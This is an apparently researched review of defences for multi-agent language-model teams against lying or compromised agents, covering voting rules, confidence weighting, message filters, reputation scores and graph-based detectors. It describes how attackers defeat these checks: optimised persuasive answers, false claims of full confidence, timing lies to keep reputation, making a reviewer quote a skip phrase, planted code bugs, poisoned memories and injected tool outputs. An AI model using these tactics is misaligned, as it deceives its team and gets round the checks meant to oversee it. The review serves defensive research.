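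Worker agents first answer the question separately. Evaluator agents then score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria: whether it contradicts known facts, invents facts, departs from the instructions, departs from the context, or reasons badly. The evaluators share their scores through a broadcast method that prevents a dishonest evaluator from sending different scores to others. Each evaluator computes the geometric median of the scores for each answer, and the answer with the highest result is selected. Jo and Park chose the geometric median because it tolerates more dishonest evaluators than Krum and Bulyan, two rules from distributed machine learning.

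On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based voting rules. Jo and Park estimated the two lower scores by assuming that the leader would propose an answer ranked about a third or halfway down the evaluators' list, rather than by running those protocols. The comparison mainly shows that the evaluators' favourite answer is better than their fourth or fifth choice. The evaluators were also much stronger models than the workers, and the paper does not report how well they would have answered the questions themselves.

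Jo and Park used one question to test how well DecentLLMs resists lying evaluators. They started with eight honest evaluators and added colluding ones, who gave a malicious worker's answer 100 points in total and every other answer zero. With up to six colluders, DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer. With seven, it chose the malicious worker's answer, although eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest.

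The paper prints the honest evaluators' total scores, so simpler rules can be checked on the same question. The plain mean would have withstood five colluders, compared with six for the geometric median and seven for the ordinary median of the totals. The geometric median fails sooner than the ordinary median because every evaluator's point pulls it with equal strength. The colluders all pull towards the same point, while honest evaluators who disagree about the criteria pull in different directions and partly cancel out. One question is not enough to rank the rules in general, but it shows that an honest majority doesn't guarantee the right choice. Jo and Park warn about disagreement among honest evaluators, and note that their malicious answers were easy to spot because the answers contained advertisements and altered numbers.

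### SecMAS: choosing the most typical answer

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes SecMAS, a rule for teams in which a manager gives each subtask to a group of agents with the same role. SecMAS embeds every agent's response and computes the cosine similarity of each pair, without using any judge model.

An adaptation of Krum returns one agent's response unchanged instead of blending the responses. Suppose a group has m agents and the operator expects at most f bad ones. Each response's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 other responses most like it. The manager uses the response with the highest score.

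In a group of ten with f = 2, each response's score is the sum of its similarities to its six nearest neighbours. If honest responses have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, each scores 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. Suppose two malicious agents send identical answers, which have a similarity of 1 to each other. If these answers have a similarity of only 0.3 to the honest ones, each scores 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 and loses. But if they differ only slightly from the honest answers, with a similarity of 0.79 to them, each scores 1 + 5 × 0.79 = 4.95 and beats the honest answers.

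Wang and colleagues prove that the chosen answer stays close to the correct one, provided the honest answers do. If every honest response has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct solution, the chosen response has a similarity above 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2 √[(m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1)].

The proof assumes that honest responses are unlikely to be far from the correct solution, and it gives a minimum probability that they are all within ε of it. Under the same assumption, a second theorem limits how close the chosen answer can be to one the attacker wants.

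For ten agents and f = 2, C² is about 10.2, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is small. In the experiments, the teams' final answers had an average similarity of about 0.78 to the reference solutions. If individual honest responses were about that close, ε would be 0.22 and the guaranteed similarity would be below −1, a bound that every response meets. The theorem also covers only how close the embeddings are, so it does not exclude the small but harmful change in the example above.

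The experimental results are much stronger than the guarantee. Wang and colleagues tested 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with two malicious agents in one group of ten. Their attack, ReMA, uses a model to draft malicious responses, test them on a copy of the team, and improve them over 15 rounds. The table shows how often attackers made the team's final answer wrong, as a range across the five fields.

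| Attacker | DecentLLMs | SecMAS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompted liars | 5–15% | 0% |
| ReMA, without inside knowledge | 47–54% | about 0% |
| ReMA, knowing the rule, the manager's model and the honest responses | 90–94% | 0–2% |

DecentLLMs failed here because its geometric median limits the influence of lying evaluators, but ReMA's liars were the agents writing the answers, who could optimise their text until honest evaluators preferred it. SecMAS has no evaluator to persuade. The gap between the first two rows suggests that tests with ordinary prompted liars can make a defence look much safer than it is.

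These attacks may not have tested SecMAS's main weakness. The target answers differed substantially from the correct ones, and in untargeted attacks the program scored responses higher the further they deviated. Both choices favor large changes over the small ones that would be hardest for SecMAS to handle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may succeed when honest responses vary in quality.

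SecMAS also depends on the operator's estimate of f. It became vulnerable when f was set to 1 but two agents lied. Wang and colleagues recommend setting f just below half the group, which hardly affected ordinary performance. For ten agents that means f = 4, which raises C² to 25 and further weakens the theoretical guarantee. The rule also needs several agents to do every subtask, and it does not protect against a bad manager.

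### When honest agents share an error

All these rules depend on honest answers clustering around the truth. If they cluster around a mistake instead, a vote or a median selects the mistake, and SecMAS selects the most typical version of it. Shared errors also make liars more damaging, as in the earlier five-voter example. In a group of nine, five honest voters can in principle outvote four liars, but if four honest voters make the same mistake, one liar who backs it gives it a majority.

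Tunctürk and colleagues include shared errors in a model of their three-agent vote on chemical hazard codes. If v is the probability that the voting procedure itself fails, then

P(team fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two agents fail).

Adding agents can reduce only the errors that the agents do not share. If the other agents all fail whenever the best agent fails, the vote can never be more reliable than that agent alone. Copies of an agent also cannot correct an error that all of them receive from an earlier stage.

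With a nearly perfect voting procedure, the team's modeled failure rate was 3.6% to 6.2%. The estimated rate was 0.05% to 3.6% for the best agent alone and 8.2% to 12.6% for the middle one. A voting procedure that failed 5% of the time would erase most of the team's advantage over the middle agent. In the experiment, the vote failed only once, when a technical error removed one agent's answer. The other two then had to agree, but one of them had left out a code.

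The experiment is weaker evidence about shared errors. The paper explains how such errors would limit a vote, but the two weaker agents never failed in the same run. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in about three runs. With so few substances, this difference could easily be chance.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did observe them. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

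k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

With φ = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best judge's 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 1,000 items.

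Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the best judge also beat the panel on two other sets of questions, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Established methods of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panels and independent judges, even when given the correct answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less overlap. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. When models share errors, their majority vote can be wrong even if one of them has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, while the majority vote was right on about 14 percentage points fewer.

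Using models from different developers helps only if they make different mistakes. The agents reading hazard codes mostly did, but Kohli's judges did not. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes they share, then choosing a voting rule based on whether most judges or only a few make the same error.

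## Weighting by confidence and filtering neighbours' messages

A majority vote gives the same weight to an agent that is nearly certain and to one that is guessing. If three agents answer independently, and one is right 95% of the time and the other two 60%, at least two of them are right only about 82% of the time. The group would do better to follow its best member, but it first has to find out which member that is. Each agent can state how confident it is, or the other agents can judge its messages and ignore the worst.

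### Letting confidence decide

Zheng and colleagues built a protocol called CP-WBFT (confidence-probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance) that weights agents by their confidence, measured in one of two ways. In the simpler version, each agent writes a number from 0 to 1 after its answer, following a scale in its prompt. In the other, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations, averaged over the words of its answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. For the two Llama models in the study, the best classifiers were correct about 85% of the time on arithmetic and 93% to 95% on safety questions.

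Each agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. Next, a program averages the confidence of the agents supporting each answer and picks the one with the highest average as the group's answer. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

Zheng and colleagues tested the protocol on groups of seven in which six agents were "Byzantine". As in their test of network positions, these six simply ran on a weaker model, and they were prompted to assess their confidence honestly. The table gives results for complete graphs, with ten questions in each test. The tests of written numbers used different questions and models from the tests of activations.

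| Task | Source of confidence | Agents right before | Agents right after | Group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Written number | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Arithmetic | Activations | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous | Written number | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| Safety questions, five labelled safe and five unsafe | Activations | 14% | 100% | 100% |

The starting figure of 14% is one agent in seven. On the ten chosen questions, the agent using the stronger model was apparently always right and the six using the weaker model always wrong. The group therefore succeeds whenever the classifier gives the strong agent the highest confidence. This is a good result for the classifier, but ten questions is a very small test.

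The arithmetic test with written numbers was easier still. If the strong agent got every question right, an overall starting accuracy of 70% means that the six weak agents were right 65% of the time, which makes them very different from six traitors.

### Why the one-third bound still stands

Without signed messages, no procedure can guarantee agreement against everything that a third or more of the members might do. Zheng and colleagues present their results as exceeding this classical limit, but a group may do well against six particular agents without such a guarantee, especially if all six are trying to get the answer right. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, make the same point about their own groups, which also kept agreeing past the limit.

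An arithmetic test also differs from the problem that Lamport and colleagues posed, in which each general reports an observation that the others cannot check, and the loyal generals must all end up using the same reports. In an arithmetic test, every agent has the whole question, so honest agents that can solve it will agree without exchanging messages, however many other agents lie.

*On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) calls a requirement trivial if some value satisfies it whatever the members' inputs are, and proves that once a third of the members may be Byzantine, only trivial requirements are solvable. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) specifies that this result applies to systems without signatures. A competition problem can be very hard and still be trivial in this sense, because its correct answer does not depend on what the other agents believe. According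 to *Make Every Word Count* (2022), one honest member is enough if a decision only has to pass a check that each member can run alone.

The bound matters more when agents hold private evidence. In the experiment where five agents each saw part of a story, the other agents could not work out what the liar had really seen, however much they reasoned.

In the debate experiments, honest language-model agents often gave up right answers after reading the others' messages, a complication the theory leaves out. A group can therefore fail at a task its agents could have solved without discussion.

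### An agent that claims to be certain

This failure is easy to cause in CP-WBFT. Suppose six honest agents give the right answer with a confidence of 0.95, and a liar gives a wrong one with a confidence of 1. In a complete graph, all six adopt the liar's answer in the first stage. Skipping that stage would not help, because the wrong answer would still have the higher average confidence, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie. The honest agents are therefore safe only if they also report a confidence of 1.

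Lee and colleagues tested this weakness in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. They point out that the original arithmetic test used ten hand-picked problems, and they replaced it with larger and harder sets. Their adversary, described earlier, always claims full confidence and sends stored answers taken from unrelated questions. They compared CP-WBFT with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in groups of seven.

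The last two columns below show how often a majority vote among the honest agents was right after six rounds in a complete graph. The first three groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The last group had four strong agents and three adversaries.

| Strong agents | Task | Strong agents right before discussion | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 81% | 49% | 78% |
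| GPT-5 | Everyday reasoning | 83–85% | 17% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 74–78% | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Competition mathematics (HMMT-25) | 100% | 10% | 93.3% |

With CP-WBFT, a single adversary made the group fail every AIME problem. The method resisted the adversary better on MATH, probably because the honest agents there, like the adversary, often claimed full confidence.

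On HMMT-25, the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents solved every problem before they read anyone else's answer. They were a majority of the seven agents, so a plain vote on the first answers would have been right every time. SAC did far less damage than CP-WBFT, but the group would have done better with that vote and no discussion.

Reading confidence from activations would stop an agent from just reporting a confidence of 1, but it requires access to the internals of every agent, including the attacker's. *Persuasion from Within* rules out that access when the attacker runs its own model. A compromise is to use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, studied debates between a Constructor and an Auditor and found that the value of these probabilities depends on the agent's job. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is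 perfect, low confidence picked out seriously flawed reasoning with a score of 0.804 for the Constructor but only 0.634 for the Auditor.

Even honest agents report their confidence poorly. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* notes that models often state high confidence in wrong answers, and trains them to report better-calibrated confidence. This training improves honest agents' reports but doesn't stop a malicious agent from lying about its confidence.

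### Self-Anchored Consensus

SAC ignores what agents say about their own reliability. Each agent follows these steps:

1. It answers the question alone, then scores its own answer from 0 (clearly wrong) to 1 (clearly right).
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer. The prompt tells it to solve the problem independently first and then compare.
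4. It lists the neighbours whose answers scored below its own and drops the lowest-scoring ones, up to a limit F that the operator sets in advance.
5. It reads the remaining answers, with the best-scored first, and revises its own. The prompt tells it to prefer answers with higher scores but to keep its own if it believes that to be correct.

The agent then scores its revised answer and repeats steps 2 to 5.

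Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With F = 2, it drops the answers that scored 0.3 and 0.2. With F = 3, it also drops the one that scored 0.6. It never drops the two highest, however large F is.

Lee and colleagues count n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents over T rounds. Seven agents discussing one question for six rounds therefore make 91 calls, compared with seven for a vote without discussion.

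Weak agents gained most from this effort. On MATH-500, agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 42% to 55% accuracy in a complete graph, while the stronger Qwen3-4B agents improved from 68% to 72%. On AIME, the stronger agents' accuracy fell from 74% to 67%.

### Which networks can afford to drop messages

An agent that drops messages may also lose access to correct information. Lee and colleagues use two definitions to describe networks where this does not happen.

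The first limits how many bad neighbours each good agent can have. A set of agents is F-local if no agent outside the set has more than F neighbours in it. The total is not limited, so a large network can contain many bad agents. In a ring of twelve where every third agent is bad, each good agent has one bad neighbour, so the four bad agents are 1-local even though they make up a third of the group.

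A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. SAC requires an (F + 1)-robust network.

A ring of four agents, A, B, C and D in that order, shows why. Suppose F = 1, and A and B believe the answer is 12 while C and D believe it is 15. Each agent has one neighbour that agrees with it and one that does not. If each agent scores the other pair's answer lower than its own, it drops that answer and keeps only the message that agrees with it. The two pairs can stay divided indefinitely, even though all four agents are honest. The ring is only 1-robust, because each agent has just one neighbour outside its pair.

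If A and C are also linked, A receives 12 from B and 15 from both C and D. It can drop only one message, so at least one 15 gets through. Likewise, at least one 12 gets through to C. This single link makes the network 2-robust, as F = 1 requires. A now always sees the rival answer, though it may still keep its own.

Having many links is not enough if they are in the wrong places. In *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) describe two groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, with one link from each agent to a partner in the other group. With four agents per group, disconnecting the network requires removing four agents. Yet it is only 1-robust, because each agent hears just one outsider and can drop that message. They also prove that checking the robustness of an arbitrary network is coNP-complete, so no efficient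 general method is known. A computer can still check robustness directly for groups as small as those in Lee and colleagues' tests.

SAC adapts W-MSR, an older filter for numerical values, but needs fewer links between agents. W-MSR drops the F highest and the F lowest values an agent receives, and its guarantee requires a (2F + 1)-robust network. SAC drops only low scores, so an (F + 1)-robust network is enough. A complete graph of seven agents is 4-robust, which allows F = 3 with SAC but only F = 1 with W-MSR. Unlike W-MSR, however, SAC does not guarantee that the honest agents' values converge.

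### What SAC guarantees

Lee and colleagues state two properties for (F + 1)-robust networks whose bad agents are F-local. First, unlike in the ring, dropping messages never splits the network into parts that cannot communicate. Second, every message an agent keeps should score at least as high as the lowest score that agent gives to any reliable agent's answer.

Both properties can hold while every agent is wrong. The second property compares scores assigned by a language model, and a model that cannot solve a problem may score an answer by how plausible it looks. If an honest agent scores its own correct answer 0.7 and a well-argued lie 0.8, it keeps the lie whatever the value of F. In step 5, the lie then appears near the top of the list and the agent is instructed to prefer high scores, so the lie gains influence.

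The second property can also fail outright when the agent doing the scoring is faulty. Suppose such an agent scores its own wrong answer 0.2, the answers of three reliable neighbours 0.9 each and a liar's answer 0.3. No answer scored below 0.2, so the agent keeps them all, including the liar's at 0.3, although the lowest score for a reliable agent is 0.9. The proof relies on the agent always removing the F lowest scores, but the procedure removes only those below the agent's own. The F-local condition does not help either, because it limits the number of bad neighbours only for agents outside the bad set, and Lee and colleagues include faulty agents in that set.

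This example does little harm in practice, since the agent also sees three much better answers. Overconfidence is more harmful. If an agent gives its own wrong answer a confidence of 0.95 and its neighbours' correct answers 0.6, it drops up to F of the neighbours that could have corrected it. Lee and colleagues identify this as a key failure mode of their method.

The attack in their experiments hardly tests these weaknesses. An answer to an unrelated question is easy to recognise as wrong, and it was dangerous to CP-WBFT only because of the false confidence attached to it. SAC discards that confidence, so it only has to recognise the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this kind of adversary, in groups of seven or nine agents that gave single answers without using tools.

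The outcome can also depend on when the discussion stops. In the everyday-reasoning test, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy in the complete graph fell from 83% to 67% after one round, was 70% after the fifth, and returned to 83% in the sixth and last. The test had only 30 questions, so some of this movement is noise, but the agents had clearly not settled on their answers.

### Trimming numbers and filtering arguments

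Filtering is simpler when the messages are numbers. Anand and Pappas asked 15 honest Llama-3.2-3B agents to agree on any whole number from 0 to 50, while adversaries pushed towards both ends of the range. A program sorted the proposals and removed the highest and lowest before the honest agents saw them. When it removed six from each end, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs, whether there were zero, two or four adversaries. Without the filter, they agreed in six, three and two runs respectively.

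Trimming improved results even with no adversaries present, which suggests that it helps partly by giving the agents a narrower range of numbers to choose from. The adversaries also behaved in the way that trimming handles best, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary proposing numbers within the honest range could evade the filter. In a second network, which was densely linked but not complete, honest agents mostly agreed even without the filter, and it added little.

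*Persuasion from Within* provides a harder test, because its liar had learned through training which arguments persuade the other agents. The researchers adapted CP-WBFT, SAC and W-MSR to debates among three honest agents and this liar. To give CP-WBFT its best chance, they measured confidence from the model's word probabilities, so the liar could not just claim to be certain. Multiple-choice options have no highest or lowest value, so the adapted W-MSR dropped the dissenting answer with the least support.

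All three filters recovered less than half of the accuracy that the group lost because of the liar. W-MSR did best, followed by SAC and then CP-WBFT. W-MSR's rule suits a group with one liar, which is usually alone in backing the wrong answer at first, but it would also filter out a lone agent that was right. The liar had not been trained against any of the filters, so one that had been might do more damage.

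Training the honest agents worked much better than filtering the messages they received. The training used debates in which the liar was present and taught the agents to prefer replies that kept to the answer they had given when the liar was absent. This restored nearly all of the lost accuracy and also protected the agents against a persuader from earlier work that they had not encountered in training.

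## Reviewers, reputation scores and the removal of suspect agents

Filters such as SAC judge each message separately, discard bad ones without repairing them, and keep no record of who sent them. A team can also correct a faulty message, give its author less weight in future, or exclude the author. All three depend on judging a particular message or agent, and a wrong judgement can harm an honest agent.

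### Challengers and Inspectors

Many agents do their assigned step and pass on whatever they received, even when they could have spotted an error in it. Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The Challenger adds an instruction to every agent's profile, telling the agent to dispute results it thinks are wrong. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, checks it and corrects any errors.

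The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved by Self-collaboration, the pipeline of analyst, coder and tester, running on GPT-3.5.

| Coder | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Told to hide errors (AutoTransform) | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Messages corrupted (AutoInject) | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Huang and colleagues report that the two remedies together recovered 96.4% of the points lost with AutoTransform, or 31.7 of 32.9. With AutoInject, the remedies recovered 93%.

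The same remedies helped much less in discussions of exam questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, tested them on groups of five GPT-4o agents answering MMLU questions. Attackers who argued for wrong answers lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 76.3%. The Challenger raised it to 80.7% and the Inspector to 79.0%, recovering about 36% and 22% of the loss. A reviewer can check a program line by line, but to reject a plausible argument about chemistry it has to rely on its own knowledge, which the attacker has given it reasons to doubt.

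### A repair stage at the end of a pipeline

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) put a malicious programmer in a pipeline like MetaGPT's and varied the size of the model that ran all the agents. The programmer had instructions to add subtle bugs and misleading comments. In one version of the pipeline, the programmer's code was final. In the other, a reviewer examined the code, and an agent called the Fixer rewrote it if the reviewer reported a problem. The table gives the share of problems solved with Qwen 3.5 models.

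| Parameters | Honest programmer | Malicious, no repair | Malicious, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| 4 billion | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| 9 billion | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| 27 billion | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |

The larger models followed harmful instructions as competently as ordinary instructions, but they could also repair the damage. With Gemma 3 models, the damage was greatest at 12 billion parameters, where repair reduced the loss from 27.4 points to 4.9. The weakness that Huang and colleagues found in linear teams therefore seems to come partly from the lack of a final agent that can change the code.

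Conditions favoured repair because the Fixer ran on the same 27-billion-parameter model as the programmer and could have written nearly all of these short programs itself. A bug in a large software project would be harder to find and fix. The programmer's prompt also presented the bugs as a way to help test reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show how willing these models would be to sabotage real work.

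Among models with at least 9 billion parameters, the attack survived repair in 19 cases. The reviewer approved the faulty code in seven of them. In eleven others, it reported a problem, but the Fixer's version still failed. In one approved case, the reviewer wrote out a successful test without running the function. The test showed the correct output, [0, 1], but the function actually returned [0, 3].

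The remaining failure came from the surrounding software, which skipped the Fixer whenever the reviewer's report contained the phrase "NO_ISSUES". The reviewer had found the bug, but it used that phrase when describing what a corrected version should achieve. An attacker who knew this rule could try to make the reviewer quote the phrase.

### Scores that follow an agent

A reputation score carries a judgement over to later questions. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent at a default score such as 0.5 and update it after each answer:

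new score = old score × (1 + η × k × r).

Here r is the quality of the team's answer, from −1 to 1, k is the agent's contribution to it, and η sets how fast scores change. The scores then serve as weights when a program averages the agents' answers, or as advice to a model that combines them.

One way to calculate k is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a reward. A program compares the quality of the team's answer with and without the agent for every combination of the other members, then takes a weighted average of the differences. This is impractical when agents talk to each other, because removing one changes what the rest say, so a judge model reads the discussion and estimates each agent's contribution instead. Shapley values can be negative. If a liar with a negative k ruins the team's answer, r is also negative, and the formula as written raises the liar's score.

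Suppose η = 0.25 and a judge credits five agents equally for good answers, so k = 0.2 for each. Each perfect answer multiplies every score by 1.05, so ten in a row raise the scores from 0.5 to 0.81. One agent then lies, with its full weight of 0.81, and the team's answer gets r = −1. If the judge blames only the liar (k = 1), the liar's score falls to 0.61, still above the starting score. If the judge blames all five equally, every score falls to 0.77.

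Even if the liar received all the blame for a lie, six more good answers would restore its score, so it could lie on every seventh question indefinitely and keep its standing. Reputation scores work better against an agent that lies often than against one that waits for an important question to lie on.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the system mainly on teams of two honest agents and three adversaries, all running on small models. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding the scores to the coordinator raised accuracy on school arithmetic from 65% to 75.5%. Most other combinations of model and task also improved, but Mistral-7B lost 7 points on open research questions when the agents worked in a chain.

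A plain majority vote did better than credibility scores on arithmetic, even though most of the voters were adversaries. Some adversaries had switched to the right answer during the discussion, so they did not all vote for wrong answers. On mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed near 31% with anywhere from one to four adversaries among the five agents, only about six points above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

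### New names and unreliable feedback

An agent whose score has dropped below the starting value can gain by leaving and returning under a new name. In the example above, two new identities would have a combined weight of 1, which is greater than the weight of a single agent that has given ten good answers. Starting newcomers at 0.1 would reduce this advantage, but an honest newcomer would then need 33 good answers to reach 0.5. A team can avoid this trade-off if someone controls who may join, which was also Douceur's answer to Sybil attacks. Even then, an attacker who takes over a trusted agent gains its reputation.

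Scores also depend on the quality of the feedback used to compute them. Ebrahimi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, a stronger model than any of the agents. When they replaced it with Llama 3.2 3B, the Qwen team's accuracy on arithmetic fell by 54%. GPT-4o mini was also a poor judge of code. On 50 programming problems, a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved 16% in a chain and 12% in a random network. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a better judge might make the team unnecessary, because it could be given the task directly. Feedback from software tests or questions with known answers avoids this problem, but many tasks have neither.

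### Finding attackers from the pattern of messages

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts off suspect agents during the discussion. After each round, a program turns every agent's statements, and the messages on every link, into embeddings. A graph neural network combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents it hears from, so it can compare what an agent says with what others told that agent, and estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker. The program then removes the outgoing links of likely attackers, who can still receive messages but can no longer send them.

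G-Safeguard's detector learned from labelled conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents, and it often worked on other teams. When DeepSeek-V3 agents in a star network answered everyday-reasoning questions, the share giving wrong answers rose from 25% to 74% over three rounds without G-Safeguard, but reached only 29% with it. After training on teams of eight, the detector also reduced the share of misbehaving agents in a team of 65 from 51% to 12%.

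However, G-Safeguard failed to protect teams running on Claude 3.5 Haiku against tool attacks, in which a tool's output contains malicious instructions. More agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies. In the star topology, for example, 25% misbehaved with it, compared with 17% without it. G-Safeguard may have silenced honest agents whose messages would have helped the others.

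### Attackers and the agents they have misled

Cutting off an attacker does not undo its influence on agents it has already persuaded. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls these agents infected. In one experiment, attackers were active for a single round. When the defence then dealt only with the attackers, attack success in the third round was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for tool attacks than when it also dealt with infected agents.

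INFA-Guard estimates separately whether each agent is an attacker and whether it is infected. If an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours in the network looks suspicious, INFA-Guard either clears the agent or checks the neighbours again. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent it rates most trustworthy, and it uses a language model to correct the replies of infected agents. This keeps the network's links intact, but the copy has the trusted agent's role and tools, so the team may lose a specialist.

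The table shows the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds in random networks.

| Defence | Everyday reasoning, GPT-4o-mini | Everyday reasoning, Qwen3-235B | Poisoned memory, GPT-4o-mini | Poisoned memory, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 79.3% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Challenger | 45.9% | 72.8% | 28.0% | 54.3% |
| Inspector | 26.9% | 76.3% | 25.5% | 34.0% |
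| G-Safeguard | 31.7% | 26.3% | 18.0% | 13.3% |
| INFA-Guard | 23.3% | 13.4% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

These rates include ordinary mistakes, so even a perfect defence would not reduce them to zero. In similar tests by Wang and colleagues, about 29% of GPT-4o-mini agents were wrong on the everyday-reasoning questions before reading any other agent's answer.

The Inspector worked with GPT-4o-mini but barely helped with Qwen on everyday reasoning, perhaps because the attackers misled it as they did the other agents. The two graph detectors performed better, but they had been trained on labelled attacks. Zhou and colleagues note that such labels may be scarce in other fields.

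When they use the network, they assume that every infected agent has a bad neighbour. But they count an agent as infected if it starts with the right answer and later gives a wrong one, and honest agents often lead each other to make that switch without any attacker.

### Tracing influence backwards

Wu and colleagues look for agents whose influence on the final answer differs from that of the others. Their method needs no training. A language model outside the team labels how each reply treats each message its author has read: +1 for agreement, 0 for little use and −1 for contradiction. Agents that end with the team's answer score +1, and the rest score −1. The program then works back through the rounds:

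score of a message = average over its readers of (label × the reader's score in the next round).

The program averages each agent's scores over the rounds. It then compares that average with each of the other agents' averages and deletes the agent's messages if the mean difference is at least 1.5.

Suppose one liar among five agents persuades nobody. The honest agents score +1 and the liar −1, so the liar differs from everyone by 2 and loses its links. But a lone agent that is right while its four colleagues are wrong gets the same scores, and the program cuts its links too. If three liars outvote two honest agents, each honest agent differs by 2 from the three liars and by 0 from its ally, an average of 1.5, so the program removes the honest agents. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks by such large groups from their claims.

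In the MMLU tests, the method correctly identified attackers in 91% of cases when the agents were equals and 93% when some reviewed the others' answers. Among equals, it raised accuracy from 76.3% to 85.4%, compared with 83.7% for G-Safeguard.

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.3 raised the detection rate to 96%, but it also cut useful links, and accuracy fell from 87% to 84%. Raising it to 1.7 reduced detection to 47% and accuracy to 82%. The example suggests one reason for the drop in detection. When two of five agents lie and persuade nobody, each liar's average difference is exactly 1.5, so a threshold of 1.7 misses both.

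### Stopping a message before anyone reads it

Removing an agent after it has spoken is too late if its message has already led a colleague to leak a password. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, screen messages before delivery. A graph neural network estimates how a message would change the state of its reader and of the rest of the team. A second network, trained only on normal conversations, tries to reconstruct the resulting states. It does this poorly when they are unlike anything it has learned, so a large error marks the message as suspicious. The threshold is

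median error + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD is the median distance of normal errors from their own median. If normal errors follow a bell curve, this is three standard deviations above the average.

SAIGuard blocks suspicious messages from outside the team. If someone has altered a message between two members, it deletes the message and asks the sender to rewrite it. This keeps honest agents in the discussion but would give a malicious sender another attempt.

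Across four kinds of attack, the average success rate was 5.4% with SAIGuard, 17.4% with G-Safeguard and 34.6% with no defence. SAIGuard's advantage over G-Safeguard came mostly from tool attacks and poisoned memories. For malicious instructions in an agent's prompt, the success rates were almost equal, at 8.5% with SAIGuard and 9.4% with G-Safeguard.

### False alarms and unfamiliar attacks

In tests with poisoned memories, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the dangerous messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were dangerous. But the usual test has three attackers among eight agents, and real attacks should be much rarer. If three in eight of the tested messages were dangerous, SAIGuard flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one message in a thousand were dangerous, it would raise about ten false alarms for every dangerous message it caught.

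Some tests are even less informative about false alarms because they fix the number of suspects in advance. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the program labels the three agents with the highest suspicion scores as attackers. If the team has three real attackers, the program removes an honest agent for each attacker it misses. In a team with no attackers, the same rule would remove three honest agents.

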